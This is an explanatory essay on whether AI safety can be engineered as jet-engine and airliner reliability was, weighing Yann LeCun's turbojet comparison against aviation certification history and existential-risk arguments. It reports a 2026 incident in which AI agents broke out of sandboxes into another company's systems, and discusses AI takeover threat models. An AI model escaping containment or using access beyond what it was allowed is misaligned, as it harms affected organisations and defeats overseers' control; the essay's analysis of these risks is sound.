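# Can AI safety be engineered as aviation reliability was, and is worry about existential risk premature?

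## What the comparison with jet engines claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks that require intelligence in people, such as translating and planning. Some leading AI researchers believe that future systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. Others think this fear is misplaced, and one of their best-known arguments is a comparison with the jet engine. A jet engine can fail in hundreds of ways, yet engineers made it so dependable that passengers cross the Atlantic without thinking about it. These researchers argue that AI will become safe in the same way, through engineering done once there is a design to work on.

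The comparison is most closely associated with Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI. Hinton and Bengio fear that AI poses an existential risk, which LeCun dismisses. According to Observer, LeCun joined Facebook in 2013 to start its AI research laboratory, became chief AI scientist of its parent company, Meta, and left in late 2025 to build a start-up, AMI Labs.

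### The terms

LeCun often calls turbojets "reliable and safe", but the two words mean different things. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specification for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it is a property of the whole system in use, including people and surroundings.

A lift can be reliable without being safe. If its specification says that the doors open within two seconds when somebody presses the button, doors that do so every time for twenty years are perfectly reliable. But they will also open when the car is three floors away, and somebody will step into the shaft. A lift that clamps its brakes whenever a sensor gives a doubtful reading is safe but unreliable, because it strands people every month without hurting anyone.

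The distinction already matters for AI. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's view that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the fault lay in leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. If he is right, this case is like the lift door, because the component followed its instructions and the system still did harm. A long record of AI doing as it is told would then not by itself show that AI is safe.

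Certification means that an authority has found, before a design enters service, that it meets published safety requirements. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Human-level AI is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, but authors differ on how much they require of it. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun reserves the term for systems with all the capabilities of humans, perhaps with better ones in some domains. He dislikes the more common phrase "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is not general at all, since a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. He also requires physical skills. In October 2026, he pointed out that no robot could yet do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car could drive itself everywhere,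 though teenagers learn to drive in hours (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). Someone who requires only desk work may therefore think human-level AI is close while LeCun, looking at the same systems, thinks it is far away.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. LeCun told Manyika he had "no question" that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. He disagrees with people who worry about existential risk over when and how this will happen and how dangerous it will be.

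### The comparison in LeCun's words

LeCun made an early version of the comparison in a video interview of 19 May 2023 for the South Korean daily JoongAng Ilbo (*AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다"…'딥러닝 아버지' 반기*). He said he had not believed for one second that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that aircraft had become safe through decades of trial and correction, and that AI needed the same process. He accepted that products sold to consumers need regulation, but opposed regulating the technology itself, since research is also how people find out how to make AI safer.

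LeCun brought in the turbojet, the first kind of jet engine to fly, a month later at a Meta press event in Paris. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports him saying that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking somebody in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" Nobody had invented turbojets in 1930, just as nobody had yet invented human-level AI, and turbojets ended up "incredibly reliable and safe". He went beyond this point about the limits of imagination to forecast that the same would happen with AI, according to NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*, which took its account from the BBC.

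LeCun, who makes the jet engine comparison, is the son of an aeronautical engineer and remains fascinated by aircraft, according to Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*. In Kahn's report of the same event, LeCun also agrees with part of what the worriers say. He thinks large language models (LLMs), the neural networks trained to predict text that power chatbots, are not safe, but that people are wrong to assume future AI will be like them: "They are right. It's not. But it's also not the future." He trusted that humanity was "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems that nobody had thoroughly tested in sandboxes. That trust looks weaker after July 2026, given his own opinion of OpenAI's sandboxes. He calls such incidents "totally preventable", and they may well be, but that does not mean they will be prevented.

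In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, another 2023 interview, LeCun set the comparison in 1960 and described a different mistake. He said people who fear a sudden AI takeover imagine someone building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people aboard without testing it, hoping for the best. He argued that nobody works like that, that airliners took "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", and that this work has not begun for superintelligence because engineers lack a good design. TIME's editors noted within his answer that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made aviation as safe as it is today.

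In October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, LeCun told the Financial Times that regulating leading AI models then would be like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925. He said the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until there was a design that could "even rival a cat in terms of learning capabilities". Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces an earlier post, from February 2023, in which he wrote that cat-level and dog-level AI must come before human-level AI, and that we were nowhere near that.

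The cat is important to LeCun's argument because his test concerns how a system learns, not what it already knows or can produce. A model may write excellent software and still fail the test if it needs vast amounts of text to learn and cannot navigate a kitchen. Success at coding or mathematics therefore does little to persuade him that AI has its turbojet. Anyone who thinks that LLMs with tools are already an early turbojet will, whatever they think of aviation, find the comparison irrelevant.

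At the end of November 2023, when Meta's laboratory turned ten, he changed both the act and the date in the comparison. 최 reported in the Korea Economic Daily (*인간 수준 AI 아직 멀었다"…AI 4대 구루, 젠슨 황에 반박*) that he said humanity would still not have crossed the Pacific and the Atlantic if people had stopped developing aircraft in the 1920s for fear of crashes. In June 2026 he responded to a proposal to ban superintelligence by saying it was like banning turbojets in 1920.

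LeCun made the newest version of the comparison on 12 October 2026, at a round table on industrial AI in Seoul. He was arguing against Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops Claude. Amodei had called a month earlier for the industry to slow down. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, for the news site iNews24, 박 (2026) reported LeCun as saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He called AI taking over the world science fiction, and said that no superpowered system can appear overnight because AI advances gradually and in many fields. He also said that developers can fine-tune LLMs to keep them from giving dangerous answers. But in Paris in 2023, he had thought that users might be able to get round any restraint on an LLM's behaviour easily.

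The changing date (1930, 1960, 1925, 1920) matters little. LeCun also changes what he compares AI with, which matters more because a reader can accept one comparison and reject another. In Paris it was a question nobody could yet answer, later a law, and then a ban. In Seoul he ranked present AI development against present aircraft building, on the condition that somebody sets proper standards, and no longer referred to a machine that had yet to be invented.

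### Three claims in one

The comparison involves three claims. The process claim is that AI will become safe as airliners did, with people repeatedly using it, studying its failures and correcting the design. The design claim is that a system can be designed to be both safe and more capable than people. LeCun proposes building in objectives so that the system cannot produce an output that violates them. The timing claim is that concern about extinction, and regulation aimed at it, are premature until such a design exists.

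Any of the three could be true and the other two false, so long as the process claim describes how machines become safe and does not promise that the method works at every level of ability. (Read as a promise, it contains the design claim.)

Suppose only the process claim is true, so that driving and medical software get safer as people fix one failure after another, as airliners did, and AI has no other way of getting safer. Refinement might still stop working at some level of ability, because no design above that level is safe. People would then want to know where that level is before they reached it, so early concern would be well timed.

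The design claim could also be true on its own. A safe superhuman system might be possible, but trial and error might never find it, because an early mistake with such a capable machine could be irrecoverable, leaving nobody able to correct the design. Engineers would then have to get most of it right beforehand, through theory and work on weaker systems, and they would need to start early.

A member of parliament who proposed a law against nuclear weapons in 1850 would have been premature. Nobody knew that atoms had nuclei, so he could not have said what the law should require. The weapons still turned out to be as dangerous as he feared, and nobody has made them safe by using them and studying the results.

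Aviation's record is evidence mainly for the process claim, and even there it needs careful interpretation. LeCun's 1930 question rightly suggests that not knowing today how to make something safe is poor evidence that nobody ever will, but it is also no evidence that somebody will. In 1930 nobody knew how to make hydrogen airships safe for passengers, and operators eventually stopped carrying passengers in them. We already know that the turbojet turned out well, but people disagree about whether superintelligence will follow the turbojet or the airship, and the comparison cannot settle that disagreement.

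LeCun has a reply to the airship case. In Paris he said of AI, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." This assumes the builders will find out in time and all of them will then stop.

### Who takes which side, and what they stand to gain

Some people who are more worried than LeCun agree with him that danger would come gradually. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security expert Schneier cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that annoying machines would appear long before belligerent ones. Schneier expects to see new risks coming, though he worries about catastrophe from AI that acts directly on the physical world. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and LeCun's usual target, holds that nobody would get a second attempt after building a superintelligence slightly wrong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants developers to show that a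 system is safe before they release it, as aircraft makers must. Hinton and Bengio have both called for a slowdown. Bengio told a Seoul conference in January 2026 that nobody yet fully understands how to design AI that performs superbly without harming people, and he asked for binding laws and treaties (ZDNet Korea, *韓 반도체, 안전한 AI 핵심 인프라...벤지오 "정책·과학 병행해야*, 2026). Amodei wants to slow the leading developers so that safety research can catch up.

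Almost everyone in this debate has money or reputation at stake. When LeCun first made the comparison, he worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and would have been hurt by licensing rules that its rivals OpenAI and Microsoft supported. He conceded to TIME that working there "colors my opinion, to some extent". He has a more direct stake in his own company, AMI Labs. Observer reports that it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, to build world models, which are learned components that predict what will follow from an action. It tells investors that LLMs will not reach human-level AI and that its own approach might. LeCun's argument that human-level AI, like the turbojet in his comparison, is still in the future rests on the same claim about LLMs. He also advises Project Tapestry, an effort to build a shared open model, which would be hurt by rules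 against open release.

LeCun in turn accuses the other side of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that the biggest firms shape to their own advantage. He accused Anthropic of lobbying "to essentially make open source illegal" in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, and earlier of using a report of an AI-driven cyberattack to frighten legislators, in The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. The leading laboratories do stand to gain from a slowdown, whatever their motive. *AI 속도조절론 ‘세기의 논쟁’… 엔비디아 “가속” MS “통제”* (민, 2026), in the daily Seoul Shinmun, noted that a slower pace would give them longer to earn back what each model costs to train, and that OpenAI alone expects to spend $750 billion on computing by 2030. Strict safety rules would also burden newcomers more than firms that can afford to comply. Bengio's organisation LawZero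 is a non-profit with no such product to protect, though it needs donors who think the danger is real.

Firms that oppose a slowdown, or change the subject, also have commercial reasons. Microsoft, which sells AI to businesses that must trust it, answered Amodei with a code of conduct that stresses human control. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called predictions of human extinction unscientific. Nvidia's sales grow with the amount of computing AI uses, and its shares fell 3.4 per cent in one day in September 2026 as investors worried about talk of a slowdown. Nvidia has also invested in AMI Labs.

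## How jet engines and airliners became reliable

Governments began to regulate aircraft before anyone had built a jet engine. In October 1919, the Allied states signed the Paris Convention, which recognised each country's control of its own airspace and required aircraft on international flights to carry a certificate of airworthiness. The US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, and federal officials started to license pilots and inspect aircraft. The French engineer Maxime Guillaume had applied for a patent in 1921 on a turbojet, an engine that compresses air, burns fuel in it and gets its thrust from the hot gas leaving the back, but nobody built his design. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a turbojet patent in January 1930, and the German Heinkel He 178 made the first turbojet flight on 27 August 1939.

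LeCun's point mostly holds, because in 1930 nobody could yet make a turbojet run, let alone say how to make one safe. But the date is a slightly weak example, since Guillaume's turbojet patent had been public for eight years by then, and airworthiness law already covered aircraft whatever engine they used.

Early jet engines were very unreliable. The ones in Germany's wartime Messerschmitt 262 fighter lasted roughly 10 to 25 hours, partly because Germany had run short of heat-resistant metals. A modern airliner's engine can run for 20,000 hours or more before it has to be removed from the wing.

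### The Comet

Britain's de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in service on 2 May 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline stopped flying its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes to address every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

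Investigators then put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and pumped the pressure up and down to simulate repeated flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Metal fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated stress, had started at the corners of openings in the skin, where the stress was much higher than the designers had calculated.

De Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin for fatigue, and the test section survived 18,000 pressurisations, more than any Comet would ever fly. But engineers had earlier pumped the same section up to as much as twice its normal pressure to prove its strength. This stretched the metal at the corners and, unknown to the company, made the section more resistant to fatigue than the cabins it sold.

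The first Comet wreck lay under the sea, and investigators could not work out the cause before the second crash. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the Comet to show that accidents from a hidden design flaw tend to repeat until somebody finds the cause, because every copy of the design has the flaw.

### How an engine earns its certificate

An American jet engine must meet Part 33 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. Europe's equivalent is CS-E, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The two sets of rules are largely similar, and in 2007 the FAA rewrote its rule on engine safety analysis to bring it into line with EASA's. The manufacturer runs the tests at its own expense, and the authority decides whether the results are good enough.

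The endurance test lasts at least 150 hours. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), most engines go through a six-hour sequence of power settings 25 times. *Airworthiness Standards*, in the US government's online edition of the rules (eCFR), requires engineers to take the whole engine apart afterward and check that every component still conforms to the design and could go on flying. The tested engine can differ slightly from the one that flies, because manufacturers have to deviate from the approved design to run the test, according to a working group's report to the FAA (2017).

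In the blade-off test, engineers make a fan or compressor blade break off at its root while the engine runs at its maximum permitted speed. They choose the blade whose loss would do the most harm. *Blade containment and rotor unbalance tests*, CustomsMobile's copy of the current rule, requires the engine to contain the damage for at least 15 seconds without catching fire or tearing loose from its mounts, unless the damage shuts it down sooner. The engine does not have to keep producing thrust.

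For the largest engines, eCFR's *Bird ingestion* requires engineers to fire a single 3.65-kilogram bird into the fan at 200 knots while the engine runs at full take-off power. The engine can pass even if the bird ruins it, as long as it doesn't catch fire, throw debris through its casing or cause any other listed hazard. The flock tests are harder to pass. The widest engines must take in four 1.15-kilogram birds within about a second without a sustained loss of more than a quarter of their thrust, then run for another 20 minutes while engineers vary the throttle.

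In *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009), John Downer, who studies technology at the University of Bristol, examines what these bird tests prove. The rules fix the weight of the birds but not the species, so testers may use a chicken in place of a gull or a duck, although birds of the same weight differ in density and shape. The small-bird test uses at most 16 birds, but an airliner in Dallas once left 430 dead starlings on the runway. Critics also complained that the test speed of 200 knots was too slow, since aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replied that faster birds could be easier on the blades, because the fan cuts them into different-sized slices. The pilots' union called this an unproven assumption.

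The argument went on for years and, as is usual in aviation, an accident partly settled it. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 leaving New York, and the pilots landed it on the Hudson River with no deaths. Fourteen years later, in 2023, the FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* added a test for the engine's core, the inner part that burns the fuel. The test covers climb and approach, when the fan turns more slowly than at takeoff. The climb version uses a speed of 261 knots, which a pilot's airspeed indicator shows as about 250 at 3,000 feet. *Turbine Engine Bird Ingestion Standards*, an FAA chart of the bird rules beside the major accidents, shows a similar delay in the 1960s. There was no standard until 1965, five years after starlings brought down an airliner at Boston and 62 people died.

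Some parts, such as turbine disks, have no backup. If a disk bursts, its fragments can go through the casing, the wing and the cabin. The FAA therefore requires manufacturers to set a maximum number of flights for each such part, and airlines must scrap the part at that limit even if it has no visible damage. The manufacturer needs an engineering plan that predicts how the part will age, a manufacturing plan to make each copy match the prediction, and a service plan that limits repairs.

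Life limits don't prevent every failure. In July 1989 a fan disk burst in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 over Iowa. The disk had flown fewer flights than its limit, but a flaw formed when the titanium was made had grown into a crack that inspectors missed. The fragments cut the pipes of all three hydraulic systems. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the other two engines and reached Sioux City, where 112 people died in the crash landing and 184 survived. The rule on life limits now requires manufacturers to assess flaws of this kind.

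The last part is a safety analysis on paper, in which manufacturers list what can go wrong and estimate how often it will happen. According to FAA guidance, more severe effects must be less likely. The rule, which LegalFix reproduces, limits hazardous effects to a predicted rate between one in ten million and one in a billion per engine flight hour. Hazardous effects include fire that the crew cannot control, debris that breaks through the engine casing, and an engine that cannot be shut down.

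An engine that simply stops counts as a minor effect. Its failure is a problem of reliability rather than safety, because the aircraft can fly on its other engine. The FAA also concedes that nobody can sensibly estimate a failure probability for some single parts, such as disks, so for those it relies on the rules about materials, strength and life limits.

### One in a billion

For the whole aircraft, the FAA and EASA require that each type of catastrophic failure, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people, happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit comes from rough arithmetic. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Officials assumed that an aircraft might have a hundred different ways to fail catastrophically,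 so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, which is one per billion hours. The rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

Engineers mostly reach the reliability figure through redundancy, which means having a second part to do the work if the first fails. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the basic calculation. If each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Engineers can thus claim a reliability that they could never measure in a laboratory.

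If an airline wants to fly a twin-engine aircraft over water up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport, the FAA looks for no more than one engine shutdown per 50,000 engine hours across the world fleet. For longer distances, the limit is one per 100,000. At one per 50,000, one of the two engines fails about once in 25,000 flight hours, and the other then has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion. Multiplying these gives about 2.4 double failures per billion flight hours.

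Multiplying the engines' failure probabilities only works if the engines fail independently. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java and lost all four engines within minutes. The crew restarted them after gliding down out of the cloud. Downer recounts that airlines had until then considered a quadruple failure so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The DC-10's three hydraulic systems also seemed independent until fragments from a single engine disk cut all three.

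### Why testing cannot show it

Suppose a manufacturer skipped these assumptions and relied on testing the aircraft for long enough. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). After T hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on λ is the rate at which this probability is only 5 per cent. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T.

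| Claim to show with 95% confidence | Hours needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Less than one failure in 50 hours | 150 |
| Less than one engine shutdown in 50,000 hours | 150,000 |
| Less than one hazardous engine effect in 10 million hours | 30 million |
| Less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours | 3 billion |

The 150 hours in the top row are the length of the endurance test. Statistically, a run with no failures shows only that the engine fails less than once in 50 hours, which would be very poor reliability. Engineers learn much more from the test because they run the engine hard and know what to look for when they take it apart, but this extra knowledge is only as good as their understanding of engines.

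Service experience can establish the shutdown rate. A hundred twin-engine aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year each will build up 150,000 engine hours in about ten weeks. But three billion flight hours would take one aircraft, flying day and night, about 340,000 years, and a thousand aircraft about 340 years. The world's jet airliners together fly something like 60 million hours a year, so they would need half a century, and most of them would be replaced in that time.

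Two papers from 1993 made this argument about software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the required tests would take thousands of years or more. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini added a rule of thumb in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*: if all you know about a program is that it has run for T hours without failing, you should give it only about an even chance of surviving another T hours.

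Backups do not solve this problem, because software has no parts that wear out at random. A program fails because somebody made a mistake in it, and two identical copies contain the same mistake. In 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its program could not handle a number that large, and its backup, which ran the same program, shut down too. Separate teams can write separate programs, but people make similar mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently from one specification and ran a million tests on each. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers would have to test a pair of programs for as long as a single program to learn how often both would fail together.

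So regulators ask the manufacturer to follow a software standard, DO-178C, rather than to give a failure probability for the software. Under the standard, the code that could do the most harm gets the most thorough specification, review and testing. Nobody can calculate from this how often the software will fail. Regulators are still working out an equivalent for machine learning.

### Why airliners are reliable all the same

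Engineers nonetheless made airliners extremely reliable without being able to demonstrate it. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes most of this reliability to learning from experience. Engineers calculated and tested everything they could, then used failures to find what they had missed.

In his account, this took decades and required habits that are expensive for companies. Manufacturers had to investigate accidents and near misses thoroughly and accept blame when they deserved it. Above all, they had to change their designs slowly, passing up new materials and layouts that promised an advantage over competitors. Most airliners still look much like the Boeing 707 of 1958, with a tubular body and engines hung under swept wings. Because designs change so little, what engineers learn from one crash still applies to thousands of aircraft.

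Downer's best example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988, an eighteen-foot section of the roof tore off the Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, fell to her death, and the pilots landed with everybody else alive. Boeing had designed the skin so that a tear would turn at reinforcing straps and open a small flap, letting the pressure out gently. Its engineers had tested this by driving 15-inch blades through a pressurised fuselage. They had also pressurised a section 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, without producing a major crack.

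But they had tested a new, sound section indoors. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, flew short hops in salty air, and came from an early batch in which the glue between the sheets of skin had not bonded properly. Salt water got in, and tiny cracks formed at a row of rivets. The cracks suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop, although Boeing's engineers had believed that such cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them.

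Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", meaning that it happened because a reasonable belief turned out to be false. He thinks such accidents are unavoidable, are more likely in novel designs, and will recur until somebody corrects the belief. The Aloha crew landed the aircraft, which preserved the evidence. He argues that if it had vanished into the Pacific, others would have failed in the same way.

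There are good objections to this account. The US accident investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance for missing detectable damage, and a passenger later told them she had noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded. Downer fairly replies that warnings are easy to recognise afterwards, but this makes his category hard to test, because almost any missed warning could qualify.

Downer's emphasis on slow change also fits awkwardly with the arrival of the jet. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), safety improved dramatically from about 1958, just as jets began to replace propeller airliners, the biggest design change in the industry's history. Better weather forecasts, navigation, air traffic control and training helped too, and none of these came from keeping aircraft designs unchanged. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose work on accidents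 Downer builds on, even counted exotic new materials among the things that made aircraft safer. A more careful version of Downer's claim would be that innovation makes any given design riskier at first, and that aviation became reliable despite a few big changes because it then spent decades refining each one.

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020), a professor of aeronautics at MIT, disputes the idea that safety engineers mainly react to accidents. She argues that they also look for hazards in advance and design them out. She was answering another theorist, Erik Hollnagel, whose picture of the field she thought bore little or no resemblance to what engineers had done for at least 70 years. Downer would agree that finding and removing hazards in advance is vital, but he thinks it stops being enough well before failure rates get as low as one in a billion.

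He also doubts that other industries can copy aviation. The practices that made jetliners reliable transfer much less well than people suppose, according to Penguin Random House's summary of his 2024 book, *Rational Accidents*. His main worry is nuclear reactors. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, or 175 million hours, which is about as many hours as jet airliners fly in three years. Reactor designs also vary a lot, and nobody could accept dozens of meltdowns in order to learn from them. The industry answers that operators can learn from small faults, and American operators set up a body to share reports of them after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. How well this works depends on whether the small faults resemble what would cause a large accident.

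If Downer is broadly right, LeCun's claim about process holds only if the design is stable enough for old lessons to keep applying, the technology is used for a great many hours, and failures leave evidence and survivors. AI companies easily accumulate hours of use, but keeping a design stable is much harder for an industry that releases new models every few months.

### The record and what it cost

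Flying became about 39 times safer between 1968–1977 and 2018–2022. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), calculated that the worldwide chance of a passenger dying in an accident or attack fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings to 1 in 13.7 million. The earliest jets were more dangerous still. By Boeing's count, the first American jet airliners had about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than two per million ten years later, though they made so few flights in 1959 that a single crash changed the rate a lot.

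The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, which killed 244 people on board. A single crash can still kill as many people. In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground.

Crashes of commercial jets have killed about 30,000 people on board since 1959. Not all of these deaths led to new engineering knowledge, because many crashes had causes that were already understood, such as pilots flying into mountains in cloud. The total also excludes the armed forces, which flew jets for a decade before airlines did and whose accidents were the source of much of the early learning. In 1954 alone, the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft of all kinds and 535 people in accidents.

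Aviation became safe through trial and error, as LeCun says, and tens of thousands of people died in the process. This was bearable because even the deadliest single accident, the collision of two 747s at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people and left everyone else alive to find out what had gone wrong.

### The 737 MAX

The industry's worst recent failure, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, had little to do with unknown physics. On 29 October 2018, a new 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard.

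Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. When the nose was already high, the engine housings produced extra lift and pushed it higher. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, Boeing added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the tailplane to bring the nose down. Boeing wanted pilots to move to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

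In the original design, MCAS could move the tailplane by only 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when the nose angle was high and g-forces were unusually strong. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed, where g-forces are ordinary. Engineers removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now activate based on a reading from one sensor, a small vane on the side of the nose, and could activate again after the pilots countered it.

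Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, and a system with that rating may depend on a single sensor. The rating was based on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds. In the simulator, Boeing's pilots faced only the tailplane movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and triggered speed and altitude warnings, all at once, and the crews had to work out what was happening while the aircraft kept diving. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

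On both flights, MCAS lowered the nose in response to a high reading, as Boeing's engineers had specified. A reliability test that compared its outputs with its specification would have found nothing wrong, as with the lift doors that open whenever somebody presses the button. The mistake was in the specification and the assumptions about people on which it was based.

The FAA missed this partly because it has never had enough engineers to check everything. It therefore authorises employees of the manufacturer to make many of the findings on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any official could, but Boeing pays them. An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In 2016 a Boeing pilot persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, when the officials responsible still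 knew only about the weaker version. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

Boeing also certified the MAX as a modification of the 737 that the FAA had first approved in 1967. Downer notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but can never perfectly define a light modification. He attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, which in his view makes them quite different from Aloha. The slow change that he credits with making airliners reliable also gave Boeing a commercial reason to present a significant change as a small one.

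The months between the two crashes are the most worrying part. Investigators recovered the flight data recorder within days of the first crash and soon suspected MCAS, whereas nobody knew what to fix after the Comet was lost near Elba. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a correction the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the FAA followed two days later.

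The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. The FAA had taken away Boeing's authority to issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and in September 2025 it let Boeing start issuing some of them again.

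## The case that AI safety is ordinary engineering and alarm is premature

The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with the view that ordinary engineering will make AI safe. Boeing's engineers made a bad mistake, 346 people died, and the engineers then corrected the software. People who hold this view expect AI to go through failures and corrections too, without any of the failures ending humanity.

LeCun has made the best-known version of the argument, though he has scattered it over many interviews. It has six premises. Four of them support the comparison with jet engines:

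1. Technologies become safe when people use them, find the faults and correct the design.
2. AI will improve by degrees, so nobody will switch on a vastly more capable system without having tested slightly weaker ones.
3. Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.
4. Developers will not deploy designs that they find to be unsafe.

The other two support the charge that alarm is premature:

5. Nobody has a design for human-level AI, so nobody can yet work out how to make it safe.
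6. Alarm does harm of its own.

Gradual improvement also supports LeCun's claim that alarm is premature. If AI will be as clever as a cat well before it is as clever as a person, engineers can wait until cat-level AI exists before they start working on safety.

### Why LeCun expects refinement to work

In April 2023, LeCun discussed a proposed six-month pause in training the most powerful models with Andrew Ng, who helped start the Google Brain laboratory. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun recalled that the first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and that the roads had no traffic signals. People made these improvements as they learned what went wrong. He wanted AI companies to try products on a small scale and to withdraw and correct any that did real harm, while research continued. He saw "no intrinsic qualitative difference" between AI and earlier technologies.

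Yann LeCun's fullest statement of the argument is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. He said that nobody made turbojets reliable by discovering a general principle of turbojet safety. He also said that engine makers such as General Electric had no separate group specialising in safety, since a better turbojet is also a safer one. In his view, AI needs no special safety provisions either, because people will want systems that are useful and controllable.

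LeCun's description of aviation is too simple, because the law requires a safety analysis of every new engine and a government authority checks it. But his point about AI can still hold. Customers want systems that follow instructions, so a company that builds one does some of the safety work while improving its product.

He told Fridman that there would be no mathematical proof of safety. Systems would sometimes do unexpected things because a guardrail (a fixed condition that every plan must satisfy) was wrong, and engineers would then correct it. He called it ridiculous to think that getting a guardrail slightly wrong would kill everybody.

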